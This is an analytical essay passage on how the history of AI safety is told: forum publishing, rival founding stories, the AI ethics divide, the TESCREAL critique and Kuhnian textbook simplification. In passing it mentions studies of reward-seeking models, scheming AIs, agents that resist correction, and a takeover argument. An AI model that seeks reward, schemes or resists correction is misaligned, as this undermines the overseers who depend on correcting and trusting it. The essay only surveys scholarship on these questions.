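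Speed is the main argument for publishing on forums. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Someone who expects superhuman machines within two years may feel there is no time to write papers. Peer review in computer science can also be poor. Reviewers are overworked and unpaid, and so many of them hand the job to ChatGPT that one leading conference has condemned the practice. On LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, authors get detailed replies quickly, and anyone can read them.

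But the people who reply tend to know each other and share assumptions. To join the Alignment Forum, a researcher must win the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough. Language researchers complain that newcomers who avoid mainstream conferences keep rediscovering existing methods. Transformer also quotes a paper that compares research on scheming AIs with the ape-language studies of fifty years ago, in which scientists who hoped to find language were too ready to see it. Peer review and formal training also earn scientists public trust that a forum can't easily provide.

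Krueger once asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at machine-learning conferences. Some said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Others said they didn't know how to write such papers or were too busy. None of these reasons implies that forums produce better research.

How well a forum works probably depends on the kind of research. A reader needs only the text to find a gap in an argument, as the exchange about Steinhardt's evidence shows. Experiments are harder to check from a post. For example, Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that they did not broadly compare their original and fine-tuned models on unrelated prompts, and a reviewer could have asked for that comparison. Companies also filter what they publish. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company sets a much lower bar for claims about how good AI will be than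 for claims about its downsides. But OpenAI did publish the reward-seeking study, which reflects poorly on its own training methods.

### Does a founding story settle the method?

Neither founding story establishes how the field should do research. If the field began with thought experiments, that is a reason for newcomers to do them only if a field should keep working as its founders did, and nothing in the history shows that it should. Omohundro reasoned about an imaginary robot in 2008 because he had no real one to test. Researchers can now test real systems for reward-seeking, although they still can't test machines far more capable than any that exist.

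In practice, people combine the stories and methods freely. Transformer traces modern alignment research to Yudkowsky, as the rationalist story does, but calls for more academic scrutiny. Leike credited philosophers but directed students to study machine learning. MIRI took up machine learning in 2016 without changing its view of where the problem came from.

A founding story can still support a method by showing that it has worked. The path from wireheading to reward-seeking is a success for the early theorists, but it is a single case that is easy to pick in hindsight. Both sides have also misjudged things. Yudkowsky expected little from the neural networks that came to dominate AI. Steinhardt and Amodei doubted Yudkowsky's smiling-faces example in 2013, then warned of a similar failure three years later. A fair comparison would need a list of what each side predicted before the results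 came in, which neither story includes.

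## What do both stories leave out, and why do textbooks simplify their history?

Both stories also leave out people who worried about dangerous machines earlier, or who worked on them in other fields. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. Wiener warned in 1960 of machines that "transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and Wang quotes this phrase in *Contesting AI Safety* (2024) when tracing the fear of extinction back to early cybernetics. Good added the idea that machines might improve themselves. Engineers were studying accidents that had already happened. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner investigated the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. They found that correcting one software bug after another wasn't enough, because the manufacturer had removed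 hardware safeguards and dismissed early reports of injuries. In 1994 Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni described a software agent that frees disk space by deleting files its user can't replace. They proposed a planning method that would respect a user's list of conditions the agent must not disturb. This problem is now called side effects, and Amodei and colleagues credit Armstrong with discussing it in a blog post published 18 years after Weld and Etzioni's work.

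### Harm to people now

A historian could add these people to either story without changing it much. AI ethics, the field that studies harms such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers, would be harder to add. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but for no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. A program that works for one group and fails for another has a robustness problem, and a developer who tested it mostly on light-skinned faces wouldn't notice it.

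The rationalist story is about threats to civilisation, so it leaves out research on harms such as the errors of gender classifiers. The omission is harder to justify in the machine-learning story, because Amodei named Google's labelling of Black people as gorillas among the failures that first interested him in safety, and *Concrete Problems* mentions fairness and privacy as related subjects. Short histories usually keep the speech recogniser that fails on accents as a robustness example but leave out the people who study whom such failures hurt.

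Safety and ethics researchers do ask different questions. Roytburg and Miller write that safety researchers often blame a failure on a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers blame social systems that encode old inequalities. Faced with the gender classifier, a safety researcher might collect more varied photographs, and an ethics researcher might ask who wants to classify people's gender and why.

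Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, trace AI ethics and AI safety to the same older work on technology ethics, the social study of science, and safety engineering. AI ethics has had two main conferences since 2018, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected all 1,770 papers from them. They found no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to AI safety, so they assembled 1,780 safety papers from their earlier review and from the websites of 35 organisations and some individual researchers. The ethics papers dealt more with injustice and harms that had already occurred, and the safety papers more with risks from future AI abilities. Both sets of papers included concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

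Roytburg and Miller measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, and had a language model check the matches. This left 6,442 papers, of which only 9.5% contained terms from both lists. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within safety or within ethics.

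If the two groups are about the same size, random pairing would give roughly 50%, so the divide is real. But 51% of these authors had used terms from both lists, and the calculation seems either to leave them out or to assign each of them to one side. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations were with other ethics researchers. For every 100 collaborations within safety, the first figure implies about 36 between the fields. The second then implies about 77 within ethics. Together these give

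(100 + 77) / (100 + 77 + 36) = 83.1%

The calculation has no category for people who work on both sides. They make up half of the regular authors, so the 83.1% figure overstates how many researchers work on only one side.

Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest co-author chains linking the two fields. This is weaker evidence than it looks that contact depends on a few people, because the figure was still 52.9% when they assigned the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the general shape of the network.

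They took their safety terms from recent surveys organised around the five problems in *Concrete Problems*. A founding story can therefore influence the data that people later use to describe the field, since the data are less likely to include researchers who study the same dangers using different terms.

Part of the hostility between AI ethics and AI safety is about attention. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician whose own sympathies are mostly with AI safety, cites two studies in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). One found that attention to AI ethics rose in 2023, after two widely publicised letters about the dangers of advanced AI. In the other, an experiment, people who had first read about AI safety concerns gave more support to work on problems in AI ethics. Häggström says neither study is conclusive. Still, they give a reason to doubt that a history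 covering both fields would reduce support for either.

### Forums, forecasts and prizes

Some critics tell a different history. In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They are less interested in who had the first idea than in how the group keeps going. According to Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, they studied web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions.

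These activities support each other. Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, and takes a job building language models because of what she read there. At work she still reads the community's papers on making such models safer. Donors pay for much of this activity. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried gave the community large sums through his Future Fund, and the community survived when his company collapsed later that year.

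Both founding stories describe ideas moving from a book to a research paper, but they leave out that somebody also had to recruit people and pay them, which this account explains. The account also fits events before 2016, when Christiano had a grant from a programme that Musk's money had started.

Its main weakness is the choice of whom to study. Ahmed and colleagues describe AI safety practitioners as people who generally want to prevent catastrophic long-term events. That description excludes the safety engineers at York and the researchers who kept a simulated Mars rover out of craters, so it is unsurprising that the remaining people have a lot in common. Career advice, prizes and favourite places to publish are also normal in academic fields, including physics. Frazier (2024) accepts that there is such a community but doubts how much it has achieved, as his title shows: *The AI Safety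 Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*.

### Eugenics and transhumanism

Gebru, who co-wrote the study of gender classifiers, and the philosopher Émile Torres have proposed the most hostile genealogy. In 2024 they argued that the ideals behind much of the effort to build AGI come from the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century, and that that movement's racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people remain widespread among those trying to build AGI. They group seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

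Part of the evidence is that the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was also president of the British Eugenics Society. Globaia, an organisation that has summarised the paper, dates the word to 1957 and the transhumanist movement to the late 1980s. People can reuse a word thirty years later without inheriting the beliefs of whoever made it popular. But in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Jaiswal (2025) distinguishes first-wave eugenicists, who tried to control who had children, from second-wave eugenicists, who hope to improve people with new technology. This makes the connection between transhumanism and eugenics more plausible, because both waves aim to produce better humans.

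The later link, from transhumanism to the rationalist story, is much better documented. Bostrom had been a transhumanist for two decades when *Superintelligence* made him famous. But *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page presenting the argument on the site of Gebru's research institute, DAIR, is about how AGI became a dominant goal in AI, not how AI safety began. The two questions overlap in the early years of the Singularity Institute, when its mission was to create a self-improving AI. They overlap much less in 2025, when Yudkowsky and Soares warned against building such a machine in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

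Torres's answer, according to Häggström, is that people in AI safety who now want to slow down will join the race as soon as they believe they have solved alignment. Nobody can test that prediction yet, but Häggström admits that there are signs in its favour. The heads of the three leading AI companies signed a statement about the risk of extinction and went on racing, and until recently suggesting a slowdown was almost taboo among people in AI safety.

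Häggström rejects most of the rest as "grievance archaeology", meaning page after page of connections to discredited ideas. He also accuses Gebru and Torres of quoting Geoffrey Hinton unfairly by cutting the second half of his statement. Hinton had said that machines smarter than people were a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but added that bias and discrimination were happening now and were urgent.

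The writer Ozy Brennan concedes more in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, agreeing that many people in Silicon Valley share assumptions they rarely notice, such as that human minds aren't unique and that AI will largely determine the future. But people who share assumptions can want opposite things. Republicans and Democrats agree that citizens should vote and disagree about nearly everything else. Yudkowsky would halt AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks people will die if it is delayed. An effective altruist may also worry about AI without wanting to live forever or settle other planets.

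Brennan thinks the real disagreement is over facts and that philosophy hardly matters. On this view, whether someone worries more about AI than about climate change depends on whether they expect AI to cause human extinction within thirty years. This is mostly right if the danger is near and likely. But if it is remote, a person's priorities depend heavily on how much they care about people who don't exist yet, so philosophy matters more than Brennan says.

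Others have objected to treating so many people as a single group. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) warns that AGI sceptics, including Gebru and Torres, risk making their target seem more uniform than it is. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) cite attributing malign intent to AI safety's founding figures as an example of how criticism can degenerate. In the same passage, they also criticise people who dismiss AI ethics as non-technical.

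Gebru and Torres also make an argument that doesn't depend on eugenics. In their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, they say that engineers can evaluate a system with a specific application by standard methods, but can't properly test an undefined system like AGI for safety. They advise researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead. Researchers can test a general system for particular faults, as Højmark and colleagues did for reward-seeking, which partly answers the objection. But a model that passes such tests may still fail in a use that nobody thought of.

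### A car crash and a cancer adviser

Other critics begin with accidents. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared each of three of the 2016 paper's five problems with failures of real systems.

Raji and Dobbe chose test driving on public roads as their example for safe exploration. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, after its software failed to identify her as a pedestrian because she wasn't on a crossing. The operator was looking at a phone, and Uber's managers rarely used the system they had for reviewing operators' behaviour. Raji and Dobbe call the company's "inadequate safety culture" the official cause, but the US National Transportation Safety Board listed it as a contributing factor and gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause.

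They also discuss a Tesla that crashed into a lorry in Florida in May 2016, a month before *Concrete Problems* appeared. The car had a working off switch, in that the driver could have overridden Autopilot, but he had come to rely on it and didn't react in time. People who study pilots and autopilots had described this kind of over-reliance in the 1990s.

Their example for scalable oversight is a cancer adviser based on IBM's Watson. A hospital in Houston spent $62 million on it. Privacy laws kept the developers from using patients' records, so the system relied on medical guidelines and journal articles. Regulators then approved a new drug based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their guidelines for lung cancer, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. The hospital ended the project before any doctor trusted the tool enough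 to use it on patients.

The example for side effects fits less well. Netflix released customers' viewing records for a competition to improve its recommendations, and customers sued over their privacy. The harm came from the company's decision to publish data, whereas Amodei and colleagues had written about what a machine does while pursuing its goal. The case shows that some harms fall outside their list, which they would have accepted because it covered only accidents.

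Raji and Dobbe conclude that researchers should derive safety problems from real cases and consult the people a system affects as well as its designers. The cleaning robot in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) has a designer but no managers, regulators or inattentive operator, so it is almost as idealised as Omohundro's chess robot. However, a few chosen cases can't show how common such failures are, and researchers who work only from cases will miss dangers that no system has shown yet.

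### Ordinary safety engineering

A milder alternative is that AI safety continues what engineers have long done for aircraft, medicines and power stations. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argued this in their 2025 review of 383 papers. On 1 November 2023 they searched two research databases, Web of Science and Scopus, for papers that combined a term for AI or machine learning with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". After removing duplicates they had 2,666 papers, and they found another 117 by following references from 11 influential papers, including *Concrete Problems*. They then excluded papers that weren't mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive, or applied only to one narrow use, which left about one in seven.

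The review sorted the papers into eight types of risk. The largest group was about noisy or unusual data, and the smallest was about undesirable behaviour, which included wireheading, agents that resist correction, and most of the papers on existential risk. The central concerns of the rationalist story are therefore a small specialty within peer-reviewed research.

The review's search terms and its exclusion of forums explain some of this. A paper on classifying noisy data is very likely to contain the word "robust", while much of the writing on agents that resist correction is on the excluded forums. The review is still good evidence against the claim that AI safety consists of worrying about extinction.

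Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh point out that work on controlling agents under constraints resembles control theory, and that work on adversarial attacks resembles computer security. These resemblances are only weak evidence of descent, because people in different fields often solve similar problems without learning from each other. Goodfellow and colleagues, for example, didn't need to know anything about aircraft to explain adversarial examples. To show descent, a historian would need citations, shared teachers or borrowed methods. Some of these links do exist, and some of the 2016 paper's suggestions on side effects draw on control theory.

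### When does an origin count against a claim?

Anyone who treats the source of a claim as proof that it is false commits the genetic fallacy. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" and also introduced regression, a statistical method that machine-learning researchers use every day, including those who measure discrimination. His views on breeding are no reason to think that regression produces wrong answers. If an origin in eugenics discredited an idea, it would discredit the machine-learning story at least as much as the rationalist one.

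Häggström therefore asks critics to address the argument for existential risk itself. He divides it into the claims that people could build a machine far better than humans at the skills needed to take over the world, that they could do so fairly soon, and that the machine's goals may conflict with human welfare unless people take great care. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible should be able to say which of these claims is wrong. This is a fair request, and facts about Huxley don't help to answer it.

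Häggström then explains his opponents' views in a similar way. He suggests that some AI ethicists dismiss existential risk because they have called it science fiction so often that they have come to believe it. He thinks others see every issue as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups, and so have trouble with a danger that would kill everyone. He calls this speculation and rightly gives his arguments about the risk first. But a psychological explanation of why critics disagree is no better as evidence than a genealogy.

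A claim's origins matter more when people can't check it and have to rely on whoever makes it. Suppose five forecasters each have a 70% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question. If they reach their answers independently, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. If four of them copy the fifth, the majority will be right only 70% of the time. Ahmed and colleagues report that many forecasters read the same forums and take advice from the same organisations, which is a good reason to give their agreement less weight. These shared influences don't make the forecast false, nor do they affect a deduction like Omohundro's, which a reader can check step by step.

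A history can also draw attention to choices that people have stopped noticing. Someone who promises AI that "benefits humanity" has some idea of what a good human life is, and it is reasonable to ask where they got it. Wang recalls that Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, asked in 2023 whether a deepfake photograph from an abusive partner wasn't existential for the woman in it. Her question challenges the decision to organise a safety summit around the risk of extinction, though it doesn't refute any estimate of that risk.

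Gebru and Torres claim that discriminatory attitudes are widespread among people building AGI. That claim needs present-day evidence, such as interviews, hiring records or the behaviour of the systems. Tracing the field's intellectual history can only suggest where to look for it.

### How a definition chooses the ancestors

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) compare three definitions of the field. They argue about the field's boundaries, not its history, but a historian would study different people under each definition, as the last column of the table shows.

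| Definition | Work it leaves out | Where a historian would look |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Conception: research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI | Work with other aims, such as justice or legitimate use of power | Anyone who tried to prevent harm from AI, including fairness researchers |
| Catastrophic Conception: research mainly on catastrophes from future systems | Most work on bias, privacy and present failures | Wiener, Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom |
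| Engineering Conception: research that applies the methods of safety engineering | Bostrom's theses, much philosophy and some policy | Leveson and accident investigators |

Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer the Safety Conception, and think many researchers would endorse it if asked but don't follow it in practice. They judge each definition by whether it explains why the field's typical projects belong together and whether it helps to reduce harm. On the first test, they point out that a language model produces both hate speech and bomb instructions because of the text it learned from. A definition of the field that covers bomb instructions but not hate speech therefore separates two problems that have the same cause.

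Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument on the second test is less convincing. They imagine one research community that ranks all projects only by how much harm each should prevent, and others that first exclude everything except work on future catastrophes, or everything except engineering. The unrestricted community does better because it can choose any project the others can. But real communities don't rank projects perfectly, and a narrow one may learn more because its members understand each other's work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would have to show that a broader definition leads actual researchers and funders to choose better projects.

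The Safety Conception also has an odd result for the machine-learning story. It selects research by its aim, so it includes Buolamwini and Gebru but probably excludes Shimodaira, who published importance weighting as a contribution to statistics. Yet Amodei and colleagues treat his method as one of the main approaches to distributional shift. A historian who wants to include both has to count work that turned out to be useful for safety, whatever its author intended, and it is then hard to decide what to exclude.

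Wang thinks the vagueness is useful. He calls AI safety a "boundary object", something that different groups can work on together without agreeing what it is. In 2022 the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights used "safe" to cover discrimination and other harms from ordinary use. California's bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, was mainly about mass casualties and very large financial losses. An AI system could meet either standard and fail the other. Politicians can support "safety" without choosing between these meanings, but historians have to choose before they start writing.

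### Why textbooks simplify

The best-known explanation of simplified histories comes from Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he argued that a science occasionally replaces its basic assumptions, and people then rewrite its textbooks. The new books include only the parts of older work that look like contributions to current problems. Students come to believe that earlier scientists were working on the same questions as their teachers, and that the science advanced steadily towards its present state.

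In one of Kuhn's examples, Newton credited Galileo with discovering that the constant force of gravity makes a falling body cover a distance proportional to the square of the time. Galileo had found the relation between distance and time, but he hadn't explained it by a constant force. Newton made Galileo appear to have answered a question that could be asked only within Newton's physics.

People also call Moldovan and Abbeel early AI safety researchers, though their work looks like a step towards the safety of advanced AI only because Amodei and colleagues later listed safe exploration alongside reward hacking. In the rationalist story, Good similarly becomes a forerunner of alignment research because of a remark about keeping a machine docile.

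Kuhn thought textbooks had a reason to simplify their history. Physics students need to learn to solve current problems, and they can do that without knowing what Galileo thought. The same is true of students learning to test language models, which is probably the main reason most introductions to AI safety include no history.

Textbooks can also use the past to justify current practice. In 1954 Gordon Allport, a leading American psychologist, named the French philosopher Auguste Comte as the founder of social psychology in a history for the field's standard handbook. Textbook writers repeated the idea. The psychologist Franz Samelson (1974) showed that they had taken from Comte what suited the psychology of their own day and ignored most of the rest. Comte's system ended in a secular religion with its own priests, which few experimental psychologists wanted to claim. Samelson called the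 result an origin myth, which gave current practice a distinguished ancestor and made it look like the natural outcome of his ideas.

Kuhn's explanation only partly fits AI safety. He was writing about sciences whose members agree on their main problems and learn them from similar textbooks. AI safety has no standard textbook, and its researchers disagree about whether biased classifiers and arguments about extinction belong to the same subject. Its histories therefore lead up to different things: research on existential safety for Burden et al., a branch of engineering for Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, and a race they want to stop for Gebru and Torres. The field is closer to the study of light before Newton as Kuhn described it, when rival schools had no common foundation and each writer had to start again from first principles.

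Samelson's explanation doesn't depend on such agreement. People in a new field may want respectable ancestors even more than people in an old one, and Turing can fill that role for AI safety much as Comte did for social psychology. Burden et al. put Turing's name in their title, although they describe his remarks as speculation. A fair test of an ancestor is whether later researchers used anything he said. I. J. Good passes, because Yudkowsky took up his idea of an intelligence explosion. Turing's case is weaker, since Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments would be the same if he had never given his lecture. People who find talk of extinction embarrassing can choose engineers as equally respectable ancestors. Gebru and Torres do the reverse and give the field a disreputable ancestor.

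Not every short history has a motive behind it, though. Samelson could compare the textbooks with what Comte had written, but few writers on AI safety have explained why they chose the ancestors they did, and most had a more ordinary reason to be brief. Roytburg and Miller needed a quick sketch of each field before they could count papers, which left room for only two philosophers and one list of problems.

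Bo and colleagues had even less space. They mention older roots in engineering and the social study of science, then write that AI safety's "initial focus" was alignment, cite *Concrete Problems* as an example, and name Bostrom and Yudkowsky as its intellectual roots. This summary leaves out safe exploration and distributional shift, the two problems that came almost entirely from machine-learning research. Bo and colleagues were introducing a survey about research with human subjects, so no reader would expect more. But whoever writes the next textbook is likely to look in papers like theirs for a sentence on how the field began.
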